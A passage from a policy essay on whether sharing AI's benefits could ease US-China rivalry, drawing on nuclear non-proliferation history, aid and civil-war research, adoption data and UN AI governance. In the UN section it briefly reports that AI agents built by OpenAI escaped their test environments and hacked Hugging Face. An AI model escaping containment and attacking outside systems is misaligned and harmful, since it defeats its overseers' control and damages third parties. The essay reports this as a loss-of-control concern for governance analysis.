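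Washington and Moscow at first agreed only on a ban. Countries without weapons objected that they would be accepting a permanent disadvantage for nothing, so the two superpowers added a promise to share technology. The historian Dane Swango doubts that this was a real trade, because the United States did not commit to favoring members and kept helping some countries outside the treaty. The offer may still have persuaded governments to join. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, although American security guarantees to allies are part of the reason.

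Civilian nuclear aid has also helped spread weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined whether India was typical by studying more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists and supplying reactors raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concluded that no help is "proliferation-proof". But he also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

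Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, responded to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig has found in his own research that countries were more likely to acquire the bomb if others gave them sensitive help, such as plants for producing weapons-grade material. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own aid programme, which earlier studies had ignored. They found that countries that received its help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that produce and reprocess reactor fuel, were more likely to seek weapons. This extends Fuhrmann's worry to the agency whose job includes preventing the spread of weapons.

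Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, was more hopeful, finding that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to succeed if they did. Miller accepts that power programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also bring political restraints. Reactors, foreign suppliers and inspectors give intelligence agencies more to watch, so other governments are likelier to notice a weapons project and apply pressure. A country that depends on nuclear power also has more to lose from sanctions.

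Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing mainly from the case of Yugoslavia that civilian nuclear cooperation can make it harder for a developing country to build weapons by changing who has influence in its nuclear establishment. Yugoslavia tried twice to develop a bomb and never built one.

Fuhrmann measures cooperation agreements, which may cover anything from training to fuel production, while Miller measures power programmes, which means commercial reactors. Part of Fuhrmann's result may also reflect who received help. In a separate study, Fuhrmann found that suppliers mostly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and found very little support for other explanations. Countries in such rivalries had reasons to want the bomb anyway. Fuhrmann controlled for security threats, but no control captures everything a frightened government knows. The evidence against sharing is strongest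 for the means to make weapons material and much weaker for power stations under inspection.

American negotiators have tried to share nuclear technology without spreading the ability to make nuclear fuel. Under a 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates gained access to American nuclear technology and gave up the right to make fuel. Officials called this arrangement the "Gold Standard". Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes how Washington then negotiated similar terms with Taiwan, although the State Department soon distanced itself from the label. The Emirates now has four working reactors, built by a South Korean company.

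An AI version might let countries run advanced models while they gave up training their own. Training a frontier model takes expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, so inspectors would have something physical to look for. But separating peaceful from military use would be harder than it is for nuclear power. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 percent of the uranium isotope that bombs need, while weapons designers want about 90 percent. A general AI model has no such threshold, because the same model can write a hospital's software and look for flaws in an enemy's.

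The nuclear bargain is also a limited precedent for Washington and Beijing because the two rival superpowers wrote the treaty together to restrain other countries, and it did little to slow the race between them. The world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. The treaty is good evidence that leading states can get third countries to accept restraint in exchange for benefits, but very weak evidence that this works between leading states.

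### Promises that lasted and promises that didn't

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, although it lacked the codes to launch them. In return it received fuel for its power stations, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia broke its promise in 2014. Ukraine had kept nothing it could use to punish the breach, and could rely only on the part of the deal it had received early.

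Iran kept more of its options in 2015, when it accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Like the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model, it could resume its work if the other side stopped providing the promised benefits. The threat to resume did not stop President Trump from withdrawing from the agreement in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the agreed limit of 3.67 percent. In June 2025 the United States bombed the enrichment sites that had made Iran's threat credible.

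Promises of money have a mixed record too. Since 1970, the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but only five of 31 donors exceeded that target in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. In 2019, OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent instead. That stake is very valuable, but the old rule would have given the nonprofit far more if profits became enormous.

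OpenAI made its pledge while the profits were hypothetical and changed it once investors could expect them. A government that won an AI race could do the same. Justen suggests moving in small steps that either side can reverse, writing commitments into treaties, and having each side deposit something valuable with a neutral party, which it would forfeit if it cheated. But after the freeze on Russia's reserves, Beijing would be unlikely to regard any account within Washington's reach as neutral.

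AI might eventually help solve the commitment problem it creates. Rendall and colleagues mention that artificial general intelligence could help monitor arms control agreements and let countries make binding commitments. Engineers might, for instance, design chips that stop working unless both governments keep approving their use. But Dennis and colleagues think controls built into chips need much more research, and a state far enough ahead might make chips without them.

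### What conditional schemes offer those left out

Some proposals would use AI's benefits to reward countries for regulating it. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies agree to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Countries would join partly because the shared benefits would offset the burden of regulation.

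In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and restricting adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in exchange for their support. It would isolate its worst adversaries until they, too, preferred to stop competing and accept the benefits.

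Such an offer could appeal to countries that have no chance of leading in AI. Trager suggests adding security guarantees for states that give up a dangerous technology, like those American allies received for forgoing nuclear weapons. But the rewards have been small so far. Dennis and colleagues report that between January 2020 and September 2023, America's export-credit bank approved nearly $8 million of financing to help countries buy American AI. Countries may also be able to turn to China, which promised technology sharing when it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). A country that can get similar help from China has less reason to accept American conditions.

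The conditions can also change abruptly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let 18 allies buy American AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, two days before it was due to take effect.

China would have good reason to see Amodei's coalition as a threat. It would be the main target of the restrictions, watch its rivals build military superiority, and receive the benefits only after giving up the means to enforce the deal. Under those conditions, the declining state in the bargaining example prefers attacking now to peace later. O'Keefe's proposal is milder because it centres on safety rules that a rival could in principle adopt, but it would reassure China only if China could join on terms similar to everyone else's.

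Amodei's supporters could reply that a large, stable lead would give democracies time to make AI safe and leave nobody strong enough to challenge them. The danger comes before the lead is secure, when a rival can still act.

The United States has made a conditional offer to a rival great power before. In 1946, when it alone had the bomb, Bernard Baruch proposed on its behalf that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and promote peaceful uses. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not accept such strict inspection. It tested its own bomb in August 1949. Many historians think Stalin would have built one whatever the terms, so the Baruch Plan's failure doesn't prove that better terms would have worked. But the Soviet Union became a founding member of the International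 Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty a decade later, after it had the bomb and a say in the rules.

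## Whether AI-driven growth in poorer countries calms great-power rivalry

Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits would send them to low- and middle-income countries. These countries would not be the main combatants in a great-power war, so their growth can affect the risk of one only indirectly. Growth might prevent local wars that would otherwise draw the great powers in. The sharing itself might change which great power the recipients lean towards. A group of recipients might even become strong enough in AI that a great power could fall behind its rival without being at that rival's mercy.

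### Where the gains go now

Microsoft (2026) estimates how many working-age people use generative AI. It bases the estimates on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries in the devices people use, and compares a richer Global North with a poorer Global South.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
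| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The first-quarter figures come from a later Microsoft report (2026), and the second-quarter figures from a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap in percentage points keeps widening, but use has grown by about a quarter in both groups, so people in the North are still about 1.8 times as likely to use AI. If the South keeps gaining about three points a year, it will reach the North's present level in about four years. The estimates are rough, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

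Counting users hides differences in how much they use AI. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports that use of Anthropic's Claude per person is about four times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income countries. Anthropic found that income per person explains most of the variation in use between countries. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that this does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income may therefore limit AI use less than Anthropic suggests, which leaves more room for policy.

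Computing power is much more concentrated than AI use. In June 2025, according to the World Bank, middle-income countries other than China and India had 48 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. All other countries, including rich ones such as Japan and Germany, share the remaining 18 percent.

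Poor countries could rent computing power instead of owning it, but few do. The World Bank estimates that high-income countries bought 84 percent of American cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14 percent, lower-middle-income countries 2 percent and low-income countries almost nothing.

Economists expect the gains to be uneven too. The IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could add more than twice as much growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better access and preparation would narrow the difference but probably not close it. *Artificial Intelligence and Growth in Advanced and Emerging Economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from data on 56 economies and 16 industries. Part of the reason, according to the OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity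 Divide* (2025), is that most of AI's gains arise in knowledge-intensive services, which poorer countries have little of.

Poorer countries could still gain from AI while falling further behind rich ones, and even a smaller gain might prevent some civil wars. But Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* that AI could at first slow growth in developing economies by raising the cost of capital.

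### Growth and civil war

Poor countries have far more civil wars than rich ones. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 civil wars in 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. These wars killed at least 16 million people, about five times as many as wars between states did in the same period. After controlling for population, terrain, ethnic mix and political stability, Fearon and Laitin found that $1,000 less income per person, in 1985 prices, was associated with 41 percent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. A country at the tenth percentile of income had an 18 percent chance of a civil war starting within a decade, compared with 11 percent at the median and 1 percent at the ninetieth percentile.

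Fearon and Laitin think higher income lowers the risk of civil war mainly because richer states have better police, armies and roads, which make it harder for rebels to survive. On this view, AI that helped a government collect taxes and run its services might do more to prevent civil war than AI that made shopkeepers more productive.

Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol found in 2010 that the link between income and civil war disappears when researchers compare each country with itself over time. Lasting features of a country, such as its colonial history, may have made it both poor and violent. If so, growth would not necessarily make it peaceful.

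War also destroys growth, so it is hard to tell whether low growth causes war. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), by Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti, addressed this problem in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. It used changes in rainfall as an instrument for growth, because rain affects the harvest and a rebellion cannot cause a drought. A fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of conflict the next year by more than 12 percentage points, or about half. Antonio Ciccone objected in 2011 that the result came from unusually wet years two years before a conflict, not from droughts, and that newer data showed no link between rainfall and conflict.

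If Miguel and colleagues are right, sudden losses of income matter as well as poverty, and AI might help with these losses sooner than it could make a country rich. In 2025, for example, India's government sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive. A farmer who knows when the rain will come is less likely to lose the seed. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries favor cheap, task-specific "small AI" of this kind over building frontier models.

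Even on Fearon and Laitin's estimate, faster growth reduces the risk of civil war slowly. Suppose AI raises annual growth by one percentage point in a country with an income of $1,000 per person. After ten years, income per person is about $105 higher than it would have been, and the odds of a civil war are about 3.5 percent lower. An 18 percent chance of civil war over a decade would fall to about 17.5 percent.

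The effect of growth on violence also depends on the kind of income it brings. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas showed that when coffee prices fell in Colombia, violence rose most in the coffee districts, because wages fell and people gave up less income by joining an armed group. When oil prices rose, violence increased in the oil districts, because armed groups had more to steal. AI that raised many people's wages would resemble a rise in coffee prices, while AI revenue that went to a government or a few firms in the capital would resemble a rise in oil prices.

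### When help arrives in a country at war

Governments can also share AI's benefits as aid, which may affect conflict differently from ordinary growth. *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (2014), by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, examines American food aid to 125 developing countries between 1971 and 2006. After a good American harvest, the US government buys surplus wheat and ships more of it abroad the next year, mostly to its regular recipients. Because the size of the harvest is unrelated to politics in the receiving countries, Nunn and Qian could use it to estimate how aid affects conflict. For the average recipient, 10 percent more wheat raised the chance of civil conflict by about 0.7 percentage points. The aid seemed to prolong civil wars more than start them, perhaps because armed groups stole it, and it had no clear effect on wars between states.

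Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett rejected this result in *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict* (2017). They noticed that American wheat production and civil war among the regular recipients had both risen and then fallen over the same decades. The method still gave the result that aid caused conflict when they assigned the aid to recipients at random, and when they replaced wheat harvests with worldwide sales of audio cassettes, which followed a similar curve. They concluded that the method would give this result even if food aid had no effect on conflict or reduced it.

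Christian and Barrett's criticism convincingly removes a reason to think that aid causes war, but it doesn't show that aid prevents war. Christoph Zürcher's *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?* (2017) reviewed 19 studies of aid in countries at war. Aid was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it, and reduced it only in areas that were already fairly secure. Elsewhere, armed groups stole the aid or attacked the projects to stop people from cooperating with the government.

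AI services such as crop forecasts may be harder for armed groups to steal than wheat, but those groups can still seize phones, bomb data centres or use the same models for their own propaganda. Governments might also use AI to find rebels, which would give rebels a reason to attack the projects that supplied it. Sharing AI benefits to prevent war is probably safest in poor countries that are still at peace.

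### From a local war to a great-power war

Outside powers often intervene in civil wars. Patrick Regan counted 150 civil conflicts between 1945 and 1999, and foreign governments intervened in 101 of them, with troops, weapons, money or sanctions. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program found foreign troops in about two fifths of the civil conflicts active in 2015. Kristian Gleditsch, Idean Salehyan and Kenneth Schultz found in 2008 that states with a civil war are substantially more likely to have military disputes with other states, usually over the civil war itself.

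Great powers have nonetheless been careful not to fight each other directly in these wars. The major exception is Korea, where a struggle between two governments, each claiming the whole country, brought American and Chinese armies into battle in 1950. In the Vietnam War, China kept up to 170,000 troops in North Vietnam to build railways and man air defences, and the United States did not invade the North, partly for fear of another war with China. In February 2018, American aircraft killed a large number of Russian mercenaries who were attacking an American-backed force in Syria, and both governments played down the incident.

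If civil wars in poorer countries account for a fifth of the risk of great-power war, which is a generous guess, and AI-driven growth prevents 3.5 percent of them, the total risk falls by 0.7 percent. Even if growth prevented half of them, the risk would fall by only a tenth. The most likely place for a war between the United States and China is Taiwan, which is rich and has no civil war for growth to prevent.

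The effect would also come late. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connections or computing they need to use AI. Building power lines takes years, and strengthening states takes decades. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that the world adds for AI doubles about every nine months. At that rate, it would increase ten-thousandfold in ten years. Preventing civil wars, which kill so many people, is an excellent reason to share AI's benefits, but sharing them can do little about a great-power crisis in the next few years.

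### Two offers to the same countries

Competition for influence moves much faster than growth. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding convention of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, a year after China proposed it. China Daily (2026) reported that WAICO will work on training, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and applications. Fu Cong said it would complement the UN and be open to all countries. At a briefing in New York, Zambian diplomat Moses Jeres said access to computing was the main obstacle for most African countries. Pakistan's ambassador said developing countries needed the means to build and adapt AI as well as finished products.

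In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. Government lenders can help finance the sales. One of Trump's stated aims was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The sales will probably go mostly to countries that can pay, as American cloud exports already do.

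In Tech Policy Press, Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij compare this competition to rivalry in foreign aid, except that middle powers can supply much less AI than aid. A country that disliked both superpowers' terms for a dam could once ask West Germany or Britain, but countries now have few alternatives to the superpowers for advanced AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij think India's large market might let it bargain for better terms.

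Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said in July 2026 that countries have the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position, because the United States controls most of the advanced chips and has more to withhold.

American conditions on AI partnerships have already pulled some countries away from Chinese suppliers. In December 2023 the Emirati AI company G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The United Arab Emirates now has the highest rate of AI use in the world, at 70.1 percent. The arrangement spread AI's benefits but also aligned the country more closely with the United States.

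Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and like-minded countries form a coalition to build AI computing capacity. When the Biden administration planned to cap chip sales to most of the world, Harithas (2025) pointed out that the countries in the middle could form their own bloc instead of joining the United States or moving closer to China.

### What rivalry in aid did before

Cold War history suggests that rival offers increase total aid. Rich countries' aid fell from about 0.33 percent of their national income in 1992 to 0.22 percent in 1997, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, though budget deficits also played a part. Rivalry also affects who receives the money. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59 percent when it takes a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. AI offers made on the same basis would favour countries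 with minerals, ports, energy or votes, which are not always the poorest countries.

India benefited from Cold War aid without joining a bloc. In the late 1950s it built three large steel plants, one with Soviet help, one with West German help and one with British help. Each donor had a reason to give, and none could demand that India refuse the others.

Egypt's experience was more dangerous, because the withdrawal of a development offer helped bring on a crisis between nuclear powers. The United States and Britain offered to help finance the Aswan High Dam in December 1955, partly to keep Soviet money out. They withdrew in July 1956, after Egypt had bought Soviet-bloc weapons and recognised Communist China. A week later President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal, saying its income would pay for the dam. During the British and French attack that followed, the Soviet premier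 sent both countries letters hinting at rocket strikes. Egypt eventually built the dam with Soviet help.

Soviet economic aid to Cuba came before the military alliance. In February 1960, the Soviet Union agreed to buy Cuban sugar and lend the country $100 million. The United States cut its own sugar purchases that July, and the Soviet Union bought the sugar instead. Soviet nuclear missiles arrived two years later. The failed American-backed invasion of 1961 was a more direct cause than the sugar trade, but by then Cuba had no alternative to Soviet support.

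These cases suggest that rival offers are safest when recipients can accept several at once, and dangerous when a giver demands exclusivity or withdraws an offer to punish a country for dealing with the other side. India could run both Soviet and British steel plants, but a country that wants the best American chips may have to remove its Chinese equipment. Spreading AI through rival blocs may therefore benefit poorer countries while making great-power relations somewhat worse. Even a programme that excluded nobody could weaken ties between Washington and Beijing, if Martin and colleagues' findings on trade with third countries apply to AI.

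Data centres also give the great powers new things to defend abroad. Epoch AI warned in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt the Gulf's investment in AI. If American companies place a large share of their computing in the Gulf, Washington will have more reason to fight there.

### A third party with capable AI

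The last route depends on what poorer and middle-sized countries could do together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and give its members access. The paper compares it with Gavi, the alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, and with the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel.

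Ho and colleagues suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that a capable and neutral coalition could make a race between great powers less destabilising, because a state that fell behind would suffer less and the coalition would counterbalance whoever came out ahead. They add that access to AI could reward countries for joining agreements to regulate it more strictly or limit its military use.

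In the first part of this argument, a neutral coalition shrinks the prize gap between the winner and loser of the AI race. Suppose the leader's AI has a capability of 100 on some scale and the laggard's best system reaches 60. If the coalition has a system at 80 and shares it with the laggard, the laggard is 20 behind instead of 40. If the coalition's system reaches only 50, sharing it makes no difference. So the coalition needs a better system than the country that loses the race, which would probably be the United States or China. Epoch AI describes both as far ahead of everyone else.

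Snidal argues that relative gains matter less when many states are involved. A strong third party would also make that argument fit AI better than it does now. But that party could become another competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

The countries outside the United States and China have about 18 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022, nearly twice China's share. A coalition that pooled it would have enough for a serious laboratory, but much of it belongs to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The coalition could not easily buy its chips elsewhere, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power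 as Nvidia in 2026. The United States could therefore cut off a coalition that helped China, and China would have little reason to regard the coalition as neutral.

Gavi also spends only roughly $2 billion a year. According to the Carnegie Endowment, America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, more than 300 times as much. Buying access from those companies, as Ho and colleagues propose, could cost the coalition less than competing with them, but a company could later end that access, or its government could order it to.

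Ho and colleagues acknowledge two further difficulties. The general-purpose systems most useful for defending against dangerous AI would also be the most dangerous if stolen or copied. And poorer members would need schools, infrastructure and local firms before they could benefit much from access.

The time needed to set up the plan is also a problem. The IAEA began work four years after Eisenhower proposed it, which was quick for an international organisation. If the AI computing capacity added worldwide kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about fortyfold in four years. A coalition starting from nothing would have to catch up with laboratories growing at that speed.

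A coalition with more modest aims might work sooner. Ho and colleagues also suggest that it could study new threats, repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure and monitor whether others were keeping to AI agreements. This work would require skilled staff and good access to models, but not the world's best model. Although the coalition would not protect a great power that had lost the race, it could give both great powers a source of information that neither controlled, which would be useful if they ever agreed on limits and each suspected the other of cheating.

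## What the UN's development mandate can and cannot contribute

A neutral source of information about AI would need official backing, experts and money. The UN has the backing of most governments and a panel of experts, but very little money. Its work on AI also leaves out military uses, which matter most to the great powers.

### What governments have authorised

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, passed two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024. The United States led the first, which promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to help reach the UN's 2030 development goals. China led the second, on capacity building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use a technology. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China was among the 123 co-sponsors of the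 American resolution, the United States supported the Chinese one, and the Assembly adopted both by consensus.

Neither resolution is binding. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) encourages governments to offer training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so no government has to provide anything it hasn't agreed to. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment". On the day the resolution passed, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used that principle to criticise American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

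In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on technology in which they decided to create a scientific panel and a regular conference. They settled the details the following August in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, no more than two from any country, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they summarise existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

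The conference, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lasts up to two days a year. If every member state spoke for three minutes, the speeches alone would take almost ten hours. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the Panel presented a preliminary report that its members had completed in three months (张, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). The members warned that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

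The next Dialogue will meet in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Governments will use the results when they review the Compact at the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, and may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

### How the texts treat military AI

All these texts exclude military AI. The American-led resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain". The Chinese-led resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". The 2025 resolution limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, and a negotiating draft of it, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities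 for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applies the same limit to the Compact.

The American-led resolution nevertheless lists promoting peace among the things that civilian AI could do. It doesn't explain how.

The Panel can still study a good deal despite the exclusion, because the most advanced AI models are commercial products. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel has described how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel can therefore study loss of control, which many models of an AI race treat as a disaster for all sides. But its remit excludes the question of whether AI could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, which matters more for the risk of preventive war.

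The UN deals with military AI separately from development. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject on 24 December 2024. Russia voted against it. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, but left open whether the rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026).

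### A fund without much in it

In September 2024 an expert group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed proposed a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Guterres developed the idea in his 2025 report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Private investors expect too little profit in the bottom two tiers, so these countries would rely on their own taxes, charity or aid to pay for a small amount of local computing, supplemented by cloud services. Financing could include loans, guarantees and shares in companies as well as grants.

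The needs are basic. In 2024, 59 percent of member states, or about 114 countries, had no national AI strategy, including 84 percent of the least developed countries.

Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, and in February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion. Split equally, that would give each of those 114 countries about $26 million, enough for roughly 750 advanced chips at $35,000 apiece, before paying for buildings or electricity. A university or health ministry could do useful work with them, but they would not affect the balance between the United States and China.

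The Panel and the Dialogue must rely on "existing resources" and donations, and the UN's resources are shrinking. The Assembly cut the regular budget from about $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026. The United States, which is responsible for 22 percent of the budget, paid nothing towards it in 2025 and owed about $2.2 billion by February 2026. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the UN's trade and development agency and its Peacebuilding Commission.

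### Why Washington objects

Washington's objection is only partly about money. In March 2025 the United States denounced the UN's 2030 development agenda, which had been the basis for its own AI resolution a year earlier. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States opposed the Dialogue at the Security Council that September, the day before its launch. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Panel still includes two American and two Chinese experts.

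"We totally reject global governance of AI," White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that month, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that bureaucracy and central control would keep AI from bringing a better future. There is a serious case for this view. A process that includes 193 governments is slow, and it gives countries with no advanced AI companies a say over those that have them. China, which trails the US in AI, also stands to gain from rules that slow the US or open up its technology.

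The US government has left some room for cooperation. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in June 2026 in working with other countries on specific security threats, which he wanted to discuss with allies.

China calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, though it has also founded its own AI organisation and agreed to direct talks with Washington. When a reporter asked whether the talks marked a change of position, a foreign ministry spokesperson presented them as compatible with the UN's role, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

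### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

The Security Council, which is responsible for international peace, can discuss what the Assembly left out. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes that Britain initiated a formal Council meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States did so in December 2024. South Korea organised another in September 2025. France, which held the Council's presidency in September 2026, convened the first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable systems. It argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which brings the technology within the Council's remit.

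Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring what models can do. Most of these proposals, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), concern safety rather than the distribution of AI's gains.

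Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, came closest to discussing sharing when he said the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. According to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), he told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. This example shows an American company benefiting directly from Chinese AI, but it also suggests why Washington may see the spread of Chinese models as a competitive threat.

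The great powers then disagreed. Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Fu Cong warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should set its own controls and that any talks should be between governments and work by consensus, Xinhua reported. Russia was closer to the United States than to China on who should set the rules.

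Xi Jinping arrived in the United States the same day, and during his visit the two governments agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these private talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. Washington was willing to discuss AI risks with Beijing, but not to give the UN authority over them.

The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution urging states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which a treaty has banned since 1967. Thirteen of the 15 members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The Council could therefore impose limits on advanced AI only if the United States, China and Russia had already accepted them.

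### What earlier sharing promises delivered

Governments have used UN agreements to promise poorer countries a share of other new resources. The table compares those promises with what these countries had received.

| Resource | Promise | What changed hands |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea minerals (1982 convention) | A share of the income from mining the international seabed | Training for a few hundred people, and no mining income in the first thirty years after the convention took effect in 1994 |
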